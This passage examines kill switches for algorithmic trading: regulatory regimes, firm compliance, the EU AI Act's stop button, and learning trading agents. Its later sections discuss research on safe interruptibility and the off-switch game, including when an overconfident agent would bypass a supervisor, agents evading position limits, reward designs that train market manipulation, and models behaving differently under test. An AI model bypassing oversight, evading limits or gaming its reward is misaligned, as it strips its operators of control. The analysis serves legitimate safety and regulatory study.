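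| What the control must cover | New orders that breach a threshold or look mistaken | Any or all unexecuted orders, on every venue | All electronic orders, by methods the exchange chooses |
| Testing | Annual review, certified by the chief executive | Annual stress test and annual test of the emergency plan | No set test |
| Open positions | No provision | The firm must plan how to manage them | No provision |

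Principles are easier to keep up to date than a list of required controls, and exchanges know their own markets well. CME, for example, had its stop logic years before the principles existed. But an exchange sees only the orders sent to it, and it earns fees on trading, so it has some reason not to burden its busiest customers. Of the three designs, the European one deals most directly with a runaway algorithm, because it puts the duty on the firm, which knows best what the algorithm was supposed to do.

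### Switches run by exchanges

Some exchanges, including CME and Nasdaq, offer kill switches even where no law requires them to. American brokers may use an exchange's tools to comply with Rule 15c3-5, but SEC staff expect them to investigate for themselves how the tools work. Brokers that trade in several markets must also coordinate the controls across them. FINRA found that some brokers did not understand the tools they relied on, and that others let the exchange set the limits without their input. A limit that suits the exchange's market may be far too high for a customer's finances.

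India relies heavily on exchanges to control algorithms used by small investors. A February 2025 circular from the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India, requires algorithmic orders to carry an identifier issued by the exchange. The exchange must be able to stop all orders from a particular algorithm with a kill switch. The rules have applied to all brokers since April 2026.

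An Indian exchange can stop one faulty program that a thousand investors are using and leave their other orders alone. This answers the objection of Thomas Joyce, Knight's chief executive, that a problem in one area should not shut down a whole firm. Investors who write their own programs have to register them only if the programs send more than ten orders a second, the threshold the exchanges set. The program in the 50-dollar example sends one order a second, so its author would not need to register it.

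### How firms comply

In 2025 the FCA examined how ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, were following RTS 6. It read each firm's latest annual self-assessment and supporting documents, requested data and met the firms to discuss particular problems. It found that the self-assessments had improved since its 2018 review, though some omitted whole topics, such as outsourced technology and the training of compliance staff.

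Most of the firms introduced algorithms cautiously, starting with small pilot trades that staff watched closely. Infinium had also traded in the smallest possible quantity, so pilot trades help only if their number is limited too. The firms differed more in how they tested algorithms in simulated markets. Some tested them on periods of market stress and added new periods as they occurred, while others tried only a narrow range of conditions. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the supplier's tests.

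Some firms' lists of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate them, so in an emergency a colleague who saw a problem might not know whom to call. Some compliance staff also knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders. RTS 6 gives compliance staff access to the kill switch, or to someone who has it, but this helps little if they cannot tell a fault from an unusual strategy.

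The FCA asked two of the ten firms for attestations, formal statements that they had fixed specified problems, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The FCA's published findings do not discuss kill switches. They are also based largely on documents, and Knight's own compliance reviews had found that its controls worked.

ESMA carried out a wider review with national regulators in 2024, prompted by the Nordic crash that followed Citigroup's mistaken order. It found that most firms had pre-trade controls, but their practices differed and were not always robust. In non-binding guidance issued in February 2026, ESMA asks firms to test these controls before using them, after major changes and after any incident that suggests a control has failed, and to count how often each one triggers. It also suggests retesting an algorithm after a change to its kill-switch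 logic. If Knight had followed a similar practice in 2005, it would have retested Power Peg when it moved the counter.

ESMA is firmest about algorithms that a firm rents or outsources. The firm must be able to suspend or terminate them without the supplier's consent or help. Otherwise, it might have to reach the supplier before it could stop a runaway program.

The Bank of England's idea of a market-wide stop for AI trading is the most ambitious British proposal of 2026, and it would go well beyond RTS 6.

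### The case for and against kill switches

Supporters of kill switches argue that they cap the loss when everything else has failed, as one might have done at Knight. Since 2012, critics have replied that a switch can leave a firm half-hedged, remove liquidity when the market needs it most, and be used too late because nobody wants to press it.

A market maker often buys one thing and sells another to offset the risk. Suppose someone presses the kill switch after a firm has bought $20 million of shares but before it has sold futures worth the same amount. If the market falls 2 percent before the firm can hedge, it loses $400,000, about as much as the program in the 50-dollar example would lose in 15 minutes. But the market could just as easily rise, so the unhedged position costs the firm roughly nothing on average, whereas a program that keeps buying at ever higher prices loses money almost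 every time.

Firms can reduce the risk by stopping only the faulty algorithm, by using a switch that still lets risk-reducing orders through, or by arranging in advance to hedge through another broker. The E-mini order of May 2010 is a harder case because that order was the hedge.

The liquidity objection is more serious for the market than for the firm. A market maker that switches itself off withdraws its bids and offers. If many firms set their automatic switches at similar levels, one large price move could trip them all and leave sellers without buyers. According to the official account, something similar happened in May 2010, when many automated systems paused as prices fell.

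A faulty program's orders are an unreliable source of liquidity, because the firm may be unable to pay for what the program buys. Letting the program run can also leave the market with less liquidity later, as the wide spreads after Knight's error suggest. If falling prices triggered kill switches, many could trip together, which is a reason to tie them instead to signs of a fault in the firm's own system, such as orders that exceed the parent order.

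The cost of pressing the switch is also visible at once, unlike the loss it prevents. Suppose that disconnecting a healthy system costs a firm $500,000 in missed business, that a runaway system loses $10 million a minute, and that one more minute of investigation would show which it is. The firm should disconnect immediately if the chance of a fault is higher than about 5 percent. Few people would be confident enough to act at 5 percent, because they would be wrong 19 times out of 20 and have to explain each false alarm to their managers.

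A written rule can take some of this burden off the person at the desk, and RTS 6 requires firms to have a policy on using the switch. If a firm disconnects a system every few months as a drill, its staff will find the real decision less daunting and will learn which orders the switch misses. Automatic limits remove the hesitation, but they bring back the danger of shutting down a healthy system.

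FIA's argument that a kill switch may be redundant seems stronger now that the FCA has found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms. But a switch is an inexpensive backup, and nobody knows in advance which controls a software change will disable. One change at Citigroup in 2021 disabled three at once. A switch would have done little against Infinium's or Everbright's programs, which had sent all their unwanted orders before anyone could have used it, so the automatic limits in Article 15 of RTS 6 probably do more good than the kill functionality in Article 12.

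### The AI Act's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that a person can oversee them, override their output and bring them to a halt in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The high-risk category is meant for uses that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It mainly covers safety-related AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and a list of uses in Annex III, including hiring, policing and border control.

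Annex III of the EU AI Act, which lists high-risk uses of AI, includes some financial uses, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not trading. ESMA confirms that AI-based algorithmic trading is currently outside the high-risk category, though the list is reviewed every year. People who deal directly with a trading system may still have to be told that it is AI.

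RTS 6 partly fills the gap left by this omission, because it applies to trading algorithms whether or not they use AI. But Article 14 starts with the developer, while RTS 6 places the whole duty on the trading firm, even if the firm bought the algorithm. Requiring the developer to build in a stop would also help a firm that rents a program it does not fully understand.

A "safe state" would be harder to define for a trading program than for a factory machine, which is usually safe once it stops moving. A trading program that stops halfway through a hedge leaves its owner with a position whose value keeps changing, and someone still has to decide what to do with it.

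## Trading agents that learn, and why stopping them differs

Every program in the earlier cases followed written instructions. A learning agent is a trading program whose behaviour comes from training on rewards or data. It can build a huge unwanted position without a fault in its code, because its training rewarded buying. If it keeps learning while it trades, it also learns from every attempt to stop it.

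### What a stop can rely on

When a trading program follows fixed rules, a firm can read the condition that ends a loop and test whether it works. The program will behave the same way next month unless somebody changes its code, settings or data.

Training produces a policy, a rule that turns market data into orders. Some firms freeze the policy before trading with it. A frozen policy may consist of millions of numbers, so no line of code shows when it will stop buying. But its response to a given situation stays the same, and stopping it today does not change how it trades tomorrow. The firm can rely on its tests only for the conditions they covered, so it needs limits outside the policy for all others.

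If the policy keeps learning during live trading, last month's test was of a different version from the one now trading. The firm has to rely on controls that work however the agent behaves, such as a position limit on a separate server or the exchange's kill switch. It can also save a copy of the policy every evening and restore an earlier one if needed, though Knight's staff made their problem worse by restoring an old version without knowing what was in it.

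A language-model agent writes a plan and carries it out by calling tools, which are functions in other software that look up a price, place an order or run code. Its operator can type an instruction to stop, and current agents usually obey, but not reliably enough for a firm to treat the instruction as a hard block. Cutting off the agent's tools is safer. If the firm withdraws the agent's permission to place orders, its orders will fail whatever it plans. But the firm has to know every route the agent has to the market. An agent that can run code and has passwords for two brokers has at least two routes, and a script it started earlier may keep trading after the agent is off.

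### Paid to keep buying

Suppose that each share an agent buys raises the price by $0.001, and each share it sells lowers the price by the same amount. After every trade, the agent's reward is the change in the market value of its holding, minus what it paid for any shares it bought or plus what it received for any it sold. The agent has bought 10,000 shares, raising the price from $40 to $50.

A program holds 10,000 shares priced at $50. Buying 1,000 more lifts the price to $51, so the shares it already held gain $10,000. The new shares cost $50.50 on average and are now valued at $51, which adds $500 and brings the reward to $10,500. Selling 1,000 shares instead would lower the price to $49 and bring a reward of minus $9,500. A program that learns by trial and error will soon find that buying brings a higher reward than selling.

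The incentive also grows with the holding. If each share bought raises the price by k, a holding of Q shares has a paper profit of kQ²/2. The first 1,000 shares earned only $500, but the profit on 11,000 shares is $60,500. To collect it, the agent would have to sell, which would push the price back down to $40. It would sell at the same average price it paid, $45.50, so the whole profit would vanish. A limit on losses will not trip until the agent sells.

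Price impact is usually nonlinear, but the agent can still have an incentive to keep buying. If the price rises with the square root of the number of shares bought, Q, the paper profit grows with Q to the power of 1.5, so each new share still adds more than the one before. The agent has more reason to stop if the price drifts back while it holds the shares, because its later rewards are then negative. An agent that gives enough weight to later rewards may connect them with its purchases, but one trained over short periods may not, particularly if its next purchase lifts the price again.

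### Changing the reward

| What the agent earns | Reward total at 11,000 shares | Does buying more still pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Market value minus cost | $60,500 | Yes, more with each purchase |
| Profit on each share sold, oldest first | $0 before any sale | Yes, because it can sell a few shares at the inflated price |
| Profit once the whole position is sold | $0 | No, unless other traders follow the price up |
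| Market value minus cost, with a charge of $2 for each share held | $38,500 | Yes, above 1,500 shares |
| Market value minus cost, with a charge of $0.0006 × Q² | −$12,100 | No, unless each share moves the price by more than $0.0012 |
| Market value minus cost, with an outside limit of 5,000 shares | It stops at $12,500 | Yes, up to the limit |

Rewarding realised profit removes the incentive only if the firm waits to count the profit until the agent has sold the whole position. Suppose the firm counts profit after each sale, and the agent sells 1,000 of its 11,000 shares at an average of $50.50. The oldest 1,000 cost $40.50 each, so the agent realises a profit of $10,000 even though the sale reduces the value of the shares it still holds.

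A firm that needs a figure sooner can value the holding at what it would bring in a sale, $45.50 a share instead of $51, which makes the profit zero from the start. This valuation needs an estimate of price impact, and if the estimate is half the true figure, half of the false profit remains. If other traders buy because the price is rising, the agent can sell to them at a real profit, so even a reward based on perfectly measured realised profit will train it to manipulate the market.

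Penalising inventory is less dependable. With a charge of $2 a share, small purchases lose money, but buying becomes profitable again once random experiments take the agent's holding above 1,500 shares. A charge that grows with the square of the holding can remove the incentive if it grows faster than the paper profit. In a thinner market, where each share moves the price by $0.002, the agent in the table would earn $48,400 by holding 11,000 shares despite this charge. Markets tend to become thinner when traders are nervous, so the penalty is likely to fail when it is most needed.

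A hard limit outside the agent caps the damage but does not change the agent's incentive. With a limit of 5,000 shares, the price is $45 instead of $51. The agent still has a reason to go to the limit and stay there, or to buy something the limit does not count, such as an option on the same share. A firm needs both a sound reward and an outside limit, because the reward determines how often the agent will test the limit.

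### Learning from being stopped

Suppose the firm stops the agent whenever it reaches 10,000 shares. An agent that learns may adapt to the stop as it would to any other market condition, and change its behaviour to avoid it. It might buy less, which the firm would welcome, or spread its purchases across accounts that the limit counts separately.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Working outside now earns at most 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry.

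Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's own actions rather than as part of its surroundings. They call an agent safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, its policy still approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) treats this as part of corrigibility, the larger problem of how to build agents that let people correct them.

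Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Suppose the trading agent holds 9,000 shares and buys another 1,000, which takes it to the limit. From there its best next action would earn $500, but the firm's stop forces a sale that loses $300. To estimate what the purchase was worth, the agent adds the immediate reward to the value of what comes next:

- Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method, uses the best action available next, so it adds $500.
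- Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action that actually came next, so it subtracts $300.

Both methods normally discount later rewards a little, but that makes no difference here. Sarsa therefore learns that approaching the limit is bad. Q-learning attributes the loss to the forced sale, which it would not have chosen, so its estimate of the purchase's value stays the same. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also give a simple fix for Sarsa, which is to update it with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

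A safely interruptible trading agent learns as if the limit did not exist, so it has no reason to evade the limit but also does not learn to respect it. If the agent's reward is the market value of its holding, it will start buying again each time the firm releases it.

The proof also requires conditions that a trading firm can hardly meet. The agent must be able to reach every situation from every other one, which is impossible once the firm is bankrupt. It must also try every action in every situation repeatedly, so the stop must sometimes fail. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, the stop could have a 10% chance of failing on the agent's hundredth visit to the limit and a 1% chance on its ten-thousandth. A position limit that always worked would keep the agent from learning what happens beyond it, which could distort its other estimates. A firm could allow such failures in a simulator,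 but no risk manager would allow them with real money.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether their approach extends easily to policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. They also set aside interruptions that the agent knows about in advance and should prepare for. A position limit is similar, because the agent can know exactly where the limit is and a firm would want the agent to slow down before reaching it. The problem is even harder when several agents learn in the same market, since stopping one changes what the others experience.

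### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent that can disable its off switch has a reason to leave it alone.

"The Off-Switch Game" describes a game in which a robot has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the person in charge. It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a payoff of zero. The robot aims to benefit the person but is unsure how much the action would benefit her.

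Suppose a trading agent at its limit could buy another 1,000 shares. It estimates a 60 percent chance of earning the firm $10,000 and a 40 percent chance of losing it $12,000, perhaps because the agent's own trades alone caused the recent price rise. Buying at once is worth $1,200 on average. If the agent waits for a supervisor who always judges correctly, the firm gets the gain and avoids the loss, so waiting is worth $6,000 on average. The supervisor's decision gives the agent information, and an agent with the same objective as the firm has no reason to refuse it.

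Real supervisors make mistakes. If this one is wrong 10 percent of the time in either direction, waiting is still worth $4,920. Bypassing her becomes the better choice only when she is wrong more than 44 percent of the time. But if the agent is 99 percent sure that the purchase is good, buying at once is worth $9,780, and waiting is worse if she is wrong more than about 1.2 percent of the time. An overconfident agent therefore has a reason to bypass a competent supervisor.

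For an agent whose uncertainty follows a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the advantage of waiting:

Δ = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here μ is the agent's average estimate of the action's value and σ² is the variance of that estimate. The term s measures how strongly the person's chance of approving rises with the action's true value, and c is the chance that she overrules the agent's best guess. The agent has more reason to wait for her decision when it is more uncertain, and more reason to bypass her when she often overrules it for no good reason. The researchers give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

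An agent that does not know what its owner wants is of little use, so designers cannot simply make it as uncertain as possible. In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. *The Off-Switch Game* models a single decision in which waiting carries no penalty and the robot can learn what the person wants only from her response. The paper acknowledges that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that the bell curve and the assumed pattern of human error are usually unrealistic, and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any kind of error. *The AI off-switch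 problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the person communicate her preferences first. When she is not fully rational, uncertainty is still necessary for the robot to keep its switch, but this analysis also covers only one round.

In trading, the price can move while the agent waits for a supervisor. In the 60 percent case, waiting for a perfect supervisor is worth $4,800 more than buying at once, but that advantage disappears if a minute's delay costs more than that.

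A position limit fits the game less well than a supervisor does, because it trips at 10,000 shares whether the next purchase is good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the switch works at random, the robot does at least as well by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off as by leaving the switch in place. A position limit is not random, but when it trips, an agent that already knows its level learns nothing about the next purchase. In the game, the agent has a reason to accept a person's review after the limit has stopped it, but little reason to preserve the limit itself.

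This game does not describe the agent rewarded on market value, because that agent takes its reward as given. It treats the next purchase as certainly worth $10,500 and any stop as a loss. Until designers can build agents that treat a reward as imperfect evidence of what the firm wants, the firm should keep the limit where the agent cannot change it.

### Thirty investors who burn their fingers

The European Central Bank published *Ex Machina*, a working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in May 2026 without endorsing its views. The paper simulates a game about withdrawals from a mutual fund, played by AI investors, rather than a trading market. The fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom make a choice. Each can redeem a share now for 1, or stay and receive up to 2, depending on the strength of the economy and how many others redeem. Redemptions hurt those who stay, because the fund must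 sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1.

The researchers varied the strength of the economy from 0.4 to 1. Every investor should redeem when it is below 0.5 and stay regardless of the others when it is above 0.77. Between those values, it makes sense for each investor to do what the others do, so in theory they could all redeem or all stay.

One group of investors used Q-learning, in 25 training runs of 500,000 rounds each. The other consisted of copies of DeepSeek's R1 language model, which were given the rules in a prompt and had no practice. In the basic version, the Q-learners all switched from redeeming to staying at a strength of about 0.56. The language models' choices matched the theory at the extremes but split in the middle range, despite the models being identical and having the same prompt. At 0.55, copies that predicted the others would stay also stayed, while those that predicted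 many redemptions redeemed. Their arithmetic was correct. At a strength of 0.60, for instance, they calculated that the two choices would be equal if 20 others redeemed, which matches the theory.

The researchers then added the risk of default. The fund now paid 2 with a probability equal to the economy's strength and otherwise paid nothing, so the average return was the same as before. The language models hardly changed their behaviour. The Q-learners redeemed far more often, even when the economy's strength was above 0.77 and staying was the better choice whatever the others did.

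The cause is known as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. At a strength of 0.8, staying is worth 1.60 on average if nobody redeems. Each default cuts the learner's estimate by 10 percent, so five in a row bring it down to 0.94, less than the certain 1 from redeeming. Such a run is rare, but long training gives it many chances to occur. The learner then stops choosing to stay, so it gets the evidence that would correct its estimate only when it stays at random. The chance of it trying a random action falls from 100 percent at the start of training to below 1 percent at the end.

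This is the reverse of the agent that keeps buying. Both respond correctly to the rewards they have received but end up trading in one direction for no good reason. The withdrawals would also be harder to stop, because each of the 30 investors makes one permitted redemption, which would not trip any individual limit.

In a further version, each investor received a slightly different private estimate of the economy's strength. The language models all reasoned the same way, redeeming if their estimate fell below a threshold, and came close to the theoretical result. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a short summary for the bank's research bulletin, describes the Q-learners as unresponsive to these estimates. In the working paper, however, the Q-learners redeemed more than theory predicts when the estimates were imprecise, but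 settled into a stable mixture of redeeming and staying. Small differences in information kept them from all redeeming at once.

The summary suggests that circuit breakers might curb such runs. But a learner trapped in a falling market by a halt could treat it as another bad experience and sell earlier the next time. The experiments did not include a halt, so they do not show whether one would help.

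### Whether similar models trade alike

Herding is a danger even if every firm's limits work. In the earlier example, each share bought raises the price by $0.001. If five firms use similar agents, each with a limit of 2,000 shares, and the same news leads all five to buy up to their limits, they raise the price from $40 to $50, just as one agent buying 10,000 shares did. Each firm's records show a modest position within its limit. If the agents are rewarded based on market value, each also earns a reward when the other four buy.

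Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warns in *Agents of change* (2026) that agents reacting the same way to the same triggers could amplify price swings in a crisis. Firms increasingly buy AI models from the same suppliers. According to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), the three largest providers supplied 44 percent of the outside AI models used by British financial firms in 2024, up from 18 percent in 2022. But these figures cover every use of AI in finance, including customer service and fraud detection, so they are weak evidence of how many trading agents share a model.

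In Alpha Arena, a series of contests run by the start-up Nof1, eight leading language models each received $10,000 of real money per contest to trade American technology shares for two weeks. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that the models made a profit in only six of 32 results and together lost about a third of their capital. They also traded differently when given the same prompt. Grok 4.20 made 158 trades, while Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418. Claude mostly bet on rising prices, but Gemini was willing to bet on falling ones.

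The contests used different models, so they don't show how copies of one model would behave. The fund experiment used identical copies, which disagreed when the rules gave them no reason to prefer one answer but followed a common way of reasoning when the private estimates gave them one. Language models also seem less inclined than people to ignore their own information and follow the crowd, though an explicit instruction to maximise profit can lead them to herd. Similar agents may therefore trade differently on a quiet day and alike when news has one obvious interpretation, which is when herding would do the most harm.

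Central banks are building a simulated market to study this. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, announced *Project Logos* (2026) on 4 June as a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It will give portfolios to language-model agents and to managers that follow fixed rules, and compare how each group invests under the same conditions. BIS says the project's aims include finding out what makes decisions correlated, whether stress amplifies the correlation and which interventions change it. The project has not yet published results.

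### What a simulated market leaves out

Most tests of trading programs use past prices, so they cannot detect an agent that drives up the price of the shares it buys. If an agent rewarded on the market value of its holdings buys 10,000 shares in a back-test, the recorded price does not change. The agent gains nothing from its own price impact, so it appears harmless. Its incentive to keep buying appears only in a market where its orders move the price.

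Backtests can also overstate a language model's skill, because its training text may describe what happened next. JPMorgan's researchers tested eight AI agents that moved money between shares and bonds in backtests covering the past two decades, according to NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan Builds AI Agents That Beat 60/40 Model in Backtests*. All eight beat a standard portfolio after adjusting for risk, the best by 0.7 percentage points a year. The researchers warned against accepting such "in-sample, overly confident answers" uncritically. Live contests such as Alpha Arena avoid this problem, but $10,000 is too little to move the share price of a large technology company, so they don't show how an agent's trades affect prices either.

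In a simulated market, prices can respond to the agents. Anand and colleagues mention an open-source market built by Lopez-Lira in 2025, in which language-model traders compete with value investors, market makers and traders who follow or oppose recent price moves. They also cite a 2024 study by Gao and others, in which a varied group of language-model investors produced price movements like those of real markets. Vidler and Walsh simulated government bond trading, where dealers and their clients trade privately in pairs, and used a language model to make the clients decide more like people.

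Researchers still choose how prices respond to trades in these markets. In the example of the agent rewarded on market value, doubling the price impact from $0.001 to $0.002 a share doubles its paper profit. Matching the price movements of ordinary days is a weak check on that choice, because a runaway agent trades far more than anyone does on an ordinary day. The fund experiment is simpler still, with no share price, no exchange and no way for an investor to sell half a holding.

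A simulation can show that a design leads to one-sided trading under stated conditions, which is enough to reject the design or test a limit on it. Researchers can also run the same simulated crash with and without a halt, which no regulator could do with the real crash of May 2010. But a simulation cannot establish how often such a crash would happen in a real market, or how large it would be.

Real-world evidence is scarce because, as Breeden notes, trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. She also points to evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in use, which would weaken even a realistic simulation. A firm that puts a learning agent into the market should therefore start with a position limit small enough that it could afford the losses if all the simulation results were wrong. Breeden would also like simulations to be used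 to explore market-wide safeguards, including a stop for faulty AI trading.

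## The Bank of England's 2026 idea of a market-wide stop for AI trading

On 30 June 2026, at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which could restrict or halt trading across the whole market if "faulty" AI models caused a "meltdown". She listed this among the questions that simulations of AI trading could help to answer, along with whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. She did not announce a rule or a plan for one.

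That sentence is all the speech contains about the stop, and it leaves open what form the stop would take. The Bank could be considering a market-wide halt with a new trigger, a block on AI orders alone, or a milder measure that only slows trading.

Breeden also said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action, in payments or trading, was "unlikely to be realistic". Letting agents act without case-by-case approval would be a bigger change in payments, where they mostly recommend purchases and people still carry them out, than in trading, where people already don't approve each child order.

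### From a parliamentary complaint to a speech

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the Bank and the FCA, accused both of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The committee wanted stress tests designed around AI, and it wanted the Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud companies under financial regulators' oversight by the end of the year.

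Breeden rejected the criticism in a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted agents in a way that threatened the whole system, though the risk could grow rapidly. The Bank was working with foreign authorities to simulate when trading agents might herd. She mentioned agents whose objectives take account of public policy as an example of a remedy. She wrote that the Bank was reviewing whether "further action or guardrails" might be needed, but the letter did not mention a market-wide stop.

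Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, responded that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" and directed her remaining criticism at the Treasury (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

The AI Consortium, which Breeden co-chairs, had discussed the weaknesses of kill switches before her speech at Sintra. Its members come from banks, technology companies and universities, and their views do not bind the Bank or the FCA. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members discussed how agents might act too quickly for the usual ways of escalating a problem and stopping a system. Some worried that a kill switch could also block payments. The June minutes record a proposal to ask whether the wider system can "observe, test, and contain" agents, as well as whether each firm can use them safely.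 Breeden used nearly the same words to put the question in her speech.

On 10 June the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. Seers reports in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* that the board warned that AI agents pose a distinct challenge to human oversight. The consultation concerns how financial institutions use AI, so a market-wide stop would need separate rules.

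Seers read the Sintra speech as a possible shift towards regulation written for AI, but Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, has since given reason to doubt that such rules are close. In an essay of 30 September, he wrote that regulation was "not, in my view, the right place to start" (Dina, 2026, *‘Not everybody always wins’*). He proposed starting with rigorous testing of new models, which regulators could over time turn into standards for finance. He also wanted regulators to establish "credible points of intervention" (The National, 2026, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*), but he was writing about advanced AI in general.

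### Fewer trading agents than the headlines suggest

*Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) covers a different idea from Breeden's, though its headline could suggest otherwise. Bailey's essay argued that society should keep the ability to intervene in AI systems and set boundaries for them. A regulator could have that power over AI models without being able to halt trades, which an exchange can do without controlling the models.

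Another headline, The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, is stronger than the speech. Breeden said that agents could amplify price swings in a crisis if they responded alike, and used "meltdown" only for the situation in which a stop might be needed. *Agents of Change, Indeed*, a post on the newsletter site Substack, goes much further, claiming that the Bank "has admitted it cannot stop an AI-driven market crash". Breeden did not admit this; she asked whether a new safeguard is needed, which does not imply that the existing ones have failed.

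The same post credits Breeden with the figure that 52 percent of finance firms use agentic AI, but her speech does not contain it. Seers attributes it to a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The figure covers finance firms in general, and a firm can use an agent to summarise documents without letting it trade. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* mentions the figure directly after a sentence about AI trading bots, so a hurried reader could conclude that half the industry uses agents to trade.

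For trading itself, Breeden relied on a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, which gives practitioners' views of how firms use AI. Those views suggest that trading firms use autonomous AI mostly for research and similar work, but they cannot show what share of orders comes from agents. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that in November 2026 traders still considered agentic trading distant, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders know their own desks well, but they have an obvious interest in saying that agents won't replace them soon.

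Agents already trade with real money on a small scale. Some cryptocurrency exchanges let customers' agents trade within limits the customers set, and language models have competed in the Alpha Arena contests.

If AI agents place few orders today, blocking them all would do little in a crash, which is a reason not to rush to build a stop. A stop may still be worth studying now, because agents could become common in less time than the almost five years the CFTC spent on Regulation AT before withdrawing it.

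### Which orders count as AI

An exchange can halt trading for everyone without knowing which orders come from AI, but to block only AI orders it would have to recognise them without slowing trading.

Exchanges could require AI orders to carry a label. Indian exchanges already issue identifiers for algorithms, and European firms must be able to trace each order to the algorithm behind it. But suppose an AI agent at a fund decides to sell 50,000 shares and passes the order to a broker's VWAP program. Because that program follows fixed rules, its child orders would carry no AI label unless the fund had passed one on. If the agent only recommends the sale and a trader clicks "OK", the order might count as human, even if the trader gave it as little thought as Citigroup's trader gave the final confirmation in 2022. Firms that wanted to avoid the stop would have a reason to add this step.

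A broad definition avoids this problem, but if it covered every program with a trained component, a stop could remove much of the market, including firms whose bids were slowing the fall. Households' own AI agents are also hard to classify, because their orders may look to a broker like any other customer's. Members of the AI Consortium have discussed the possibility that widely used AI tools could influence many consumers at once.

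Even perfect labels would not show whether a stop would help. In both made-up markets below, traders try to sell 110,000 shares in a minute and buy 70,000, so 40,000 lack a buyer.

| | AI sells | AI buys | Others sell | Others buy | Shares without a buyer if AI orders are blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents drive the fall | 60,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Agents cushion the fall | 40,000 | 60,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |

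Blocking AI orders halves the excess selling in the first market and increases it by 50% in the second. Whoever runs the stop would need to know whether the labelled orders in each market it covers are mostly to buy or to sell.

### A trigger before the price falls

Breeden's condition was that faulty AI models had caused the collapse, which nobody could establish during a crash. The official account of the May 2010 crash took almost five months, and researchers still dispute its causes. The word "faulty" is also too narrow, because the E-mini algorithm was following its instructions that day, and agents that herd may each be working as designed.

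A trigger therefore has to use something that people can measure at the time.

| Possible trigger | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A large fall in prices | Exchanges can measure it at once | It comes late and does not reveal the cause |
| Labelled orders mostly on the selling side | It may appear before a large fall | Bad news can produce the same pattern |
| Kill switches tripping at several firms | It suggests a shared fault | Firms would have to report each use within seconds |
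| A supplier's warning about a faulty model | It does not depend on prices | The supplier may not know of the fault |

The consortium's working group on contagion distinguished problems that spread within minutes, for example after a supplier's outage, from errors that build up slowly across firms. Slow errors may become apparent only when somebody compares the firms, which no exchange or trading firm can do with its own records alone.

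An early trigger would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a system detects 99 percent of AI-driven crashes and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of other days. If such a crash happens once in 1,000 trading days, or about every four years, there will be about ten false alarms for each real one. That rate might be acceptable if each alarm paused trading for five seconds, as in the E-mini market, but it would be hard to defend if each alarm closed the market for the day. Stops should therefore be shorter when the trigger is less certain.

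### Who would decide

The Bank could not run a stop alone, because it supervises banks and large investment firms, while the FCA supervises Britain's exchanges and many of the firms that trade on them. Breeden mentioned in her April letter that the Bank meets market participants partly to learn how firms outside its remit use AI.

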